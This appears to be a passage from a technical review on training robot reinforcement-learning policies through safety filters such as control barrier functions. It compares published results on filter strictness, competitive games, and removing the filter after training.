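Much of the theorem still holds if a filter is too strict but consistent. Suppose the filter accepts only some of the safe actions, passes those unchanged and replaces every other action with an accepted one. The same proof then shows that training finds the best policy within the smaller set of accepted actions. If the filter in the two-route example also blocked the 30-step route and left only a 60-step route, the trained policy would earn 0.55 instead of 0.74.

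A filter that is too lax is more dangerous, because training rewards the policy for exploiting the filter's errors. Suppose the critic wrongly accepts the short route, and the robot crashes there in a share p of attempts and earns nothing on those attempts. The short route still has the higher expected return as long as (1 − p) × 0.82 exceeds 0.74, so training would favor it at any crash rate below about 9.8 percent.

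The ablations in *FAITH* show both effects. A simulated robot on a line had to stay within 1 unit of the centre, but its reward was highest 2 units away. Each policy was trained with either a learned filter or a CBF filter that limits velocity but ignores the robot's limited acceleration. The first row gives the best possible safe controller, which is known for this system. Returns closer to zero are better.

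| Filter during training and testing | Return | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| None needed (best safe controller) | −219.4 | 100% |
| Learned filter | −220.6 | 100% |
| Learned filter, a quarter of the weight on safety | −208.2 | 0.01% |
| Velocity CBF, α = 0.5 | −241.4 | 99.95% |
| Velocity CBF, α = 3 | −187.5 | 0% |

The two lax filters gave better returns than the best safe controller, but with them the robot left the permitted region in nearly every episode. With half the weight on safety instead of a quarter, the learned filter still achieved a safety rate of 99.99 percent, so only a larger change removed nearly all protection.

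The full method also worked on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, which had to walk without entering a protected area. Its safety rate was 99.95 percent, and it kept 97 percent of the unfiltered policy's return. Adding a velocity CBF to the unfiltered policy worked almost as well, with a safety rate of 99.71 percent and virtually the same return, so training with the filter gained little here. Under strong pushes, the learned filter had the highest safety rate, 85.5 percent, but its return was 80, compared with 115.5 for the next safest method. The robot often avoided the protected area by falling away from it, which the safety rate does not count as a failure. *FAITH* applies the theorem of Oh and colleagues to an ideal version of its filter and states that the theorem gives no guarantee for the learned filter.

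### Policies that nobody can retrain

The theorem gives no lower limit on the return of a policy that did not train with the filter, and in the two-route example that return is zero. *FAITH* also compared returns in a simulated car task, where the policy's return was 19.2 when it trained through the filter and 9.0 when it did not. The policy that did not train through the filter also had a lower safety rate, 98.4 percent instead of 100, possibly because it proposed more unsafe actions.

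A finished filter can still be used to train new policies. *FAITH* froze its learned filter and trained a new policy through it, which achieved a return of 18.5 and a safety rate of 100 percent. Training this way requires a reward and many episodes of practice, usually in a simulator. VLA policies mostly learn by imitating demonstrations, which the theorem does not cover because imitation does not search for the best return. For these policies, the varied demonstrations of Huang and colleagues are a practical substitute, but they do not guarantee optimality.

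### Competitive games

Wu and colleagues extend the theorem to games between two robots in which a robot that violates safety loses immediately. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. They prove that if both players have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game among safe policies. If a player could gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game, it could propose the same actions in the filtered game, where the filter would pass them unchanged, and gain there too. Their result does not cover opponents that play unsafely.

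Wu and colleagues trained a Q-CBF filter against an adversary, then trained the game policies with the filter running, partly against earlier versions of those policies. They compared the result with four policies trained without the filter, testing each of the four with and without it. The table shows each method's average win rate against the others.

| Training method | Symmetric game: no filter | Filter added | Attack and defence: no filter | Filter added |
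|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8% | 53.5% | 51.4% | 41.6% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 37.6% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.6% |
| Lagrangian method | 37.2% | 44.6% | 63.0% | 49.5% |
| Trained with the filter | – | 76.5% | – | 77.5% |

Adding the filter after training changed the win rates only slightly in the symmetric game, but lowered three of the four win rates by 10 to 22 percentage points in the game with an attacker and a defender. The policy trained with the filter won far more often in both games. Better safety does not explain this lead. In the symmetric game, the policy trained with a penalty had a safety rate of 89.2 percent with the filter added, almost the same as the 90.0 percent of the policy trained with the filter, but its win rate was 23 percentage points lower.

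Wu and colleagues also measured how badly the strongest opponent in the tournament could beat each policy. Against the policy trained with the filter, that opponent's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 11 percentage points, compared with 54 to 75 points against the other policies. The 11-point margin is only a lower limit on how exploitable the policy is, because nobody trained an opponent specifically to defeat it.

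On the real four-legged robot, the policy reached the target line in 7 of 10 rounds against a human defender and held off a human attacker in 7 of 10. The best comparison policy succeeded in 5 and 6 rounds, respectively, but there were too few trials to confirm the difference. Wu and colleagues say it is still unknown how far a policy can fall short of equilibrium when its filter is imperfect.

### Removing the filter after training

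If a policy has learned to propose safe actions, the filter may seem unnecessary. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, train a policy with a CBF filter and then deploy it alone. Like the filter of Molnar and colleagues, theirs corrects velocities rather than motor commands. A second part of the method adds a term to the reward:

min{∇h(q) · v + αh(q), 0} + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1

q is the robot's position, v is the proposed velocity and v_safe is the filtered velocity. The first part penalises proposals that violate the barrier condition, and the rest penalises the size of the correction. The sum is zero when the proposed velocity needs no correction.

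Yang and colleagues tested the policies in 1,000 random simulated environments, where a point had to reach a goal among obstacles.

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

A policy trained with the filter alone came to depend on it, and when the filter was removed, it did worse than a policy trained without one. Adding the reward term prevented most of this. The reward term also accounts for nearly all of the success without the filter, since adding the filter in training raised the success rate by only 0.8 points, too little to show an effect. When the motion was randomly disturbed, adding the filter in training raised the rate more, from 87.6 to 91.7 percent. The policy trained with both still did better with the filter, and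 removing it raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 percent.

The strongest argument for removing the filter after training comes from their humanoid, which climbs stairs without seeing them. In the simulator, the filter uses the position of the next stair to keep the swinging foot from hitting it. The real robot lacks this information, so it could not run the same filter, but its policy can learn to infer the stairs from its joint movements. The trained robot climbed stairs 30 cm high, where a policy trained without the method stumbled. Removing the filter also saves computing time and avoids abrupt corrections caused by noisy position estimates.

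Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, argue for keeping the filter during training. They trained policies to fly a simulated drone along a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted space, using a predictive filter with a known model. They trained some of the policies with the filter and a penalty on the squared size of its corrections. The highest possible return was 250.

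| Training | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a low penalty, the policy relied on the filter so heavily that it could hardly fly without it. With a higher penalty, it earned the same average return with or without the filter. But every policy, even those with the highest penalties, violated the limits without the filter, while none did with it.

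Training with the filter had a modest benefit in simulation, where a policy trained with a violation penalty instead reached a return of 210.3 once it had the filter. On a real drone, with five flights per policy and a maximum return of 375, the return was 316.1 after training with the filter, 311.7 after training with only a violation penalty, and 263.5 after training with neither. The filter also made training much safer. In simulation, the drone broke a limit in 0.22 percent of training steps, compared with 67 percent under the best violation penalty.

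If the filter can run on the robot, a developer can use a correction penalty and also keep the filter on permanently. In the drone simulation, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 reduced the filtered return by less than 2 percent and roughly halved the abruptness of the motor commands. With the higher weight, the policy could usually keep the drone flying if the filter stopped working, but its unfiltered returns varied widely and it no longer stayed within the limits.
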